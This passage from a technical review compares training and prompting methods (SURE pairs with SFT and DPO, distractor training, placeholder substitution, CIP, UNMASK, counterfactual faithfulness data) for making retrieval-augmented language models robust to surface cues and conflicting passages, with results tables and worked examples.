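Yang and colleagues used surface pairs from SURE to train Llama-3.1-8B. They selected cases in which an edit had switched a model's answer between right and wrong. Each case had a question, a right answer, a wrong answer, and two versions of a passage, both containing the right answer. They made two training examples from each case, for a total of more than 30,000. They then compared two training methods.

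In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to give the right answer to each version of a passage. If it answered "1931" from Passage A but abstained on Passage C, the two training examples would pair each passage with "1931".

In direct preference optimization (DPO), each example also includes the wrong answer. If x is the prompt, y⁺ the right answer and y⁻ the wrong one, the loss is

L = −log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ] )

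Here π is the model's current probability, π₀ is its probability before this training, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and β sets how strongly the loss responds to a change. As a made-up example, suppose β is 1 and both answers start at 0.40, so the loss starts at log 2, about 0.69. If training moves the right answer to 0.60 and the wrong one to 0.20, the bracket becomes log 1.5 − log 0.5, about 1.10, and the loss falls to 0.29. The loss rewards the model for moving away from the particular mistake that the edit produced.

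The table gives the robustness rate, the percentage of outcomes that the edits left unchanged.

| Test set and training | Style | Source | Sentence order | Format | Metadata |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIG_Wiki, untrained | 10.0 | 15.5 | 20.0 | 24.0 | 94.0 |
| SIG_Wiki, supervised | 96.5 | 94.5 | 99.0 | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| SIG_Wiki, preference | 96.5 | 96.0 | 96.0 | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| SIG_Trivial, untrained | 87.5 | 93.5 | 93.0 | 90.8 | 97.0 |
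| SIG_Trivial, supervised | 88.5 | 91.5 | 95.0 | 96.3 | 99.0 |
| SIG_Trivial, preference | 94.5 | 94.5 | 97.3 | 95.8 | 98.0 |

The rise from 10.0% to 96.5% may overstate the benefit of training, because SIG_Wiki consists of pairs on which the untrained model had already failed. The training examples also came from the same pipeline, which started with 1,000 questions, so the model may have seen some of the test questions with their answers during training.

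SIG_Trivial is a better guide to ordinary use because its questions and web pages come from elsewhere and nobody selected them for failures. On its style edits, preference training reduced the share of inconsistent outcomes from 12.5% to 5.5%. Supervised training reduced it only to 11.5%, which could easily be chance, and made the model slightly less consistent when another model had paraphrased the passage.

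Preference training therefore seems to teach something that carries over to new text. But neither method used content pairs, and a reader that ignored its passages and repeated answers from its weights would have a robustness rate of 100%. Testing the trained models on passages like D would show whether they became more stable because they use the passages better or because they rely on them less.

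### Larger models, notes and reasoning

Yang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Robustness generally rose with size, but robustness to changes in style, source and sentence order fell markedly from 32 to 72 billion. Metadata edits had little effect at any size.

They also tried Chain-of-Note, a method in which the model writes notes on the passages before it answers, and compared DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length, with its base model, DeepSeek-V3. These are the robustness rates:

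| Type of edit | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B with notes | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 78.5 | 74.0 | 96.5 | 84.5 |
| Source | 76.0 | 81.7 | 93.6 | 87.3 |
| Sentence order | 88.6 | 66.7 | 95.6 | 83.3 |
| Format | 92.5 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 87.0 |
| Metadata | 95.0 | 91.0 | 96.5 | 87.5 |

Notes made the model more consistent when passages were paraphrased, but less consistent for the other four types of edit. R1 was less consistent than V3 for all five types.

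When a model reasons at length, its answer has more opportunities to change by chance, even when the prompt is identical, so R1's inconsistency doesn't establish that reasoning makes a model depend more on format or style. Running each prompt twice would show how much of the inconsistency is due to chance. A method can also raise accuracy and lower the robustness rate, if it corrects many answers for one version of a passage and fewer for the other.

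These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. In the 2026 experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the order of two reports strongly affected Qwen3.5-27B's choices but barely affected GPT-6 Sol's. That test covers only one surface feature, but the gap between the two models is large enough to make any general claim about "language models" doubtful.

### Training on distractors

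SURE's training examples always contain the answer, so a reader can't learn from them what to do with Passage B. Amiraz and colleagues trained two Llama models on distractors, using 800 questions from Natural Questions with five passages each. Half of their "hard" examples had one relevant passage and the four most distracting passages they had found or generated. The other half had five distractors. The target was always the correct answer, even when no passage contained it.

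For comparison, they trained the same models on the top five passages from an ordinary reranker. The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy, in percent, on test questions with and without a relevant passage in the prompt.

| Training passages | Natural Questions: without | Natural Questions: with | PopQA: without | PopQA: with | TriviaQA: without | TriviaQA: with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 12.8 | 56.7 | 8.7 | 61.3 | 39.8 | 86.4 |
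| Top reranked | 19.9 | 63.2 | 18.0 | 75.1 | 58.4 | 87.5 |
| Hard | 32.0 | 59.8 | 21.6 | 71.2 | 68.9 | 87.0 |

Hard training helped mostly when no passage contained the answer. When a passage did contain it, hard training lowered accuracy by 3.4 points on Natural Questions and 3.9 on PopQA, compared with training on reranked passages. The smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, was more accurate overall with hard training on all four test sets, including one not in the table.

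This experiment taught the model to answer from its weights when the retrieved passages don't help. A model with the date in its weights should therefore answer 1931 when given Passage B. This is useful in a quiz, where only the answer counts, but not in a system that checks claims against clinical guidelines, because the user would get an answer that the guidelines don't contain. To teach abstention, a researcher could keep the same passages and make "I cannot tell" the target answer whenever all five are distractors.

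### Hiding names and adding causes

Two other methods change what the model reads. Gui and Ji (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, try to stop a model from relying on familiar associations between events:

1. A language model finds the events in a problem, such as "husbands set the alarm", and replaces them with placeholders.
2. A program gives each placeholder a random capital letter.
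3. The main model trains on the rewritten problems, and new problems go through the same steps.

The main model can then use the logical structure of the problem but not its expectations about husbands or alarms.

They tested this on PrOntoQA, a set of logic problems, and CLadder, a set of problems about cause and effect. Each set had an ordinary version and one with the events swapped, so that the stated facts conflicted with common sense. After training on 100 ordinary PrOntoQA problems in the usual way, Qwen2.5-3B got 99.75% right on ordinary problems and 61.50% on swapped ones. With letters in place of events, it got 89.00% right on ordinary problems and 83.75% on swapped ones.

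With so little data, accuracy on ordinary problems fell by almost 11 points. With 90% of the data, it fell by less than one point, and accuracy on swapped problems rose from 58.00% to 91.50%. Step-by-step reasoning also raised GPT-4o's accuracy on swapped problems, from 67.00% to 80.25%, without any training. Reasoning may therefore reduce reliance on familiar associations even if it doesn't make answers more stable when the format changes.

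Gui and Ji did not test the method on retrieved text. A similar program could replace "Tarn Bridge" with "K" in the question and the passages after retrieval. A reader that knew the bridge's date could no longer recall it from the name, but a reader that answers with the only year in the text would still do so. Replacing names can also remove information needed to answer some questions. If a question asks which American president signed a law, for example, the reader may have to know that a person named in the passage was a president.

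*CIP* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds information instead of hiding it. A separate model with 7 billion parameters reads the supplied text and writes a chain of causes and effects, which goes into the main model's prompt. The main model needs no training. The paper reports an average gain of 2.6 points in the "attributable rate", a measure of how well the source supports the answers, across seven models including GPT-4o and Llama-3.1.

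The paper also proves that the method can't increase the risk of an unsupported answer, assuming that the rewritten input keeps every fact needed for the answer and carries no trace of any spurious feature. The result is hardly surprising under those assumptions, and it isn't clear whether a 7-billion-parameter model can produce such an input. CIP also leaves the original text in the prompt, so the main model can still respond to that text's format or repeated keywords.

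CIP is meant for long and noisy retrieved text, but the causes and effects it extracts may not be the facts that determine the answer. For Passage B, it would probably write that rust led the council to close the bridge to lorries. This is accurate, but it draws attention to a passage that doesn't give an opening date. The attributable rate doesn't measure whether an answer would stay the same if the format changed, or whether it would change if the date did. The reported gain is therefore weak evidence that CIP makes models rely on the right facts.

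### Finding cues that nobody listed

SURE's training covers only the edits its designers thought of, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that other spurious features may exist. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses a four-stage method to search for such features automatically in text classifiers.

First, a language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a small piece of code that returns true or false. For retrieved passages, one pattern might be "the passage contains exactly one four-digit number".

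Second, a program runs every rule on the data and keeps those that are associated with a label. One measure it uses is the odds ratio. In the earlier collection of 1,000 passages, the odds of being relevant were 400 to 100 with a heading and 100 to 400 without one, so the odds ratio was 4 / 0.25 = 16. A rule must pass on two separate parts of the data, because some of the many candidates will fit one part by chance.

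Third, a language model edits the examples so that the rule becomes false while the right label stays the same. If x is the original text, x′ the edited one and y the associated label, the effect is

Δp = p(y | x′) − p(y | x)

A clear average fall means that the classifier was using the cue, or something the edit changed along with it.

Fourth, the rules divide the training data into groups, such as contradictions with and without the word "never". The researchers balance these groups and retrain the classifier so that the cue is less useful.

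On MNLI, the second stage produced ten cues. The third stage confirmed that BERT used nine of them and that RoBERTa, a similar model with more pretraining, used six. Neither model used the cue that pairs "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, even though its odds ratio was 10.01. A strong correlation in the data was not enough to predict what a model had learned.

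The best retraining method raised BERT's accuracy by 12.6 points, to 65.0%, on HANS, a test in which the words shared by two sentences are misleading. RoBERTa gained 4.1 points. On a set of online comments, a different retraining method raised BERT's accuracy for the group it classified least accurately from 59.0% to 71.8%. Earlier work had reached 70.1% using hand-labeled groups. No retraining method was best on both tasks, so identifying a cue isn't enough to determine how to remove it.

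The third stage depends on edits that preserve the label, and 94 of the 100 accepted edits checked did so. The method also can't find cues that are hard to express as a rule, such as topic or writing style, which are among the cues that matter most in retrieval. Ravuru and Srivastava did not test UNMASK on retrieved text. Still, length, format and the position of a name are easy to write as rules, so the first three stages could help a RAG developer decide which surface pairs to build.

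### What if the edited fact was the true one?

Unlike training on surface pairs, training on content pairs rewards the reader for some wrong answers, such as answering 1954 to Passage D when the bridge opened in 1931. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) provides 99,094 training examples of this kind, drawn from SQuAD and TriviaQA, with the answer in each passage replaced by another name or value of the same type. A program makes the replacements from a bank of 76,953 names and other terms, so no paid editors are needed. *SI-FACT* (2025) presents a training method with the same goal and tests it on passages that contradict what the model knows, counting a model as faithful if it follows the misleading passage.

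How much this costs depends on how often the retrieved text is wrong. Let c be the probability that the passage gives the right answer and m the probability that the model's weights do, and suppose that the two are independent. A reader that always follows the passage instead of its weights gains and loses

gain = c(1 − m)

loss = (1 − c)m

With made-up values of c = 0.95 and m = 0.60, it gains 38 answers in every 100 and loses 3. With easier questions, where m = 0.98, it gains about 2 and loses about 5. The same training can therefore help with obscure or recent facts but do harm with well-known ones. If the text was written to mislead, like Shah and Ozgur's false article, c is close to zero, which changes the calculation further.

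Other researchers choose the opposite target. *When to Trust Context* (2025) alters the answer in a passage, in steps from subtle to blatant, and counts a reply as correct only if it gives the original answer, which for Passage D would be 1931. A model can't be trained to meet both targets with the same prompt, so a developer has to decide which one the system needs, or state it in the instructions.

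*FutureBench* (2026) includes two prompts that state it. One tells the model to answer from its own knowledge first, then read the passage and keep its first answer if the two disagree. This would keep Passage D from misleading a reader that already knows the date. It would also make the reader reject corrections, although being able to replace outdated facts is one of the main reasons to use retrieval. If historians found that the bridge had opened in 1930, and the owner updated the collection, the reader would still answer 1931.

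*Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models* (2025) argues that a model's reliance on retrieved text should be adjustable, because the quality of that text varies. A developer could then set reliance high for a curated set of guidelines and lower for the open web. Somebody still has to choose the setting, and a single value for a whole collection won't distinguish a false page from the rest.

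No setting of this kind helps when Passages A and D appear in the same prompt, because following the text could mean giving either answer. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, tested seven models on 5,781 examples of conflicts within the supplied text, including misinformation and facts from different times, and found that the models still fell short. Training for this case would need another kind of pair, in which both dates stay the same and only the evidence for them changes. For example, the council's records would support 1931 in one version and 1954 in the other.
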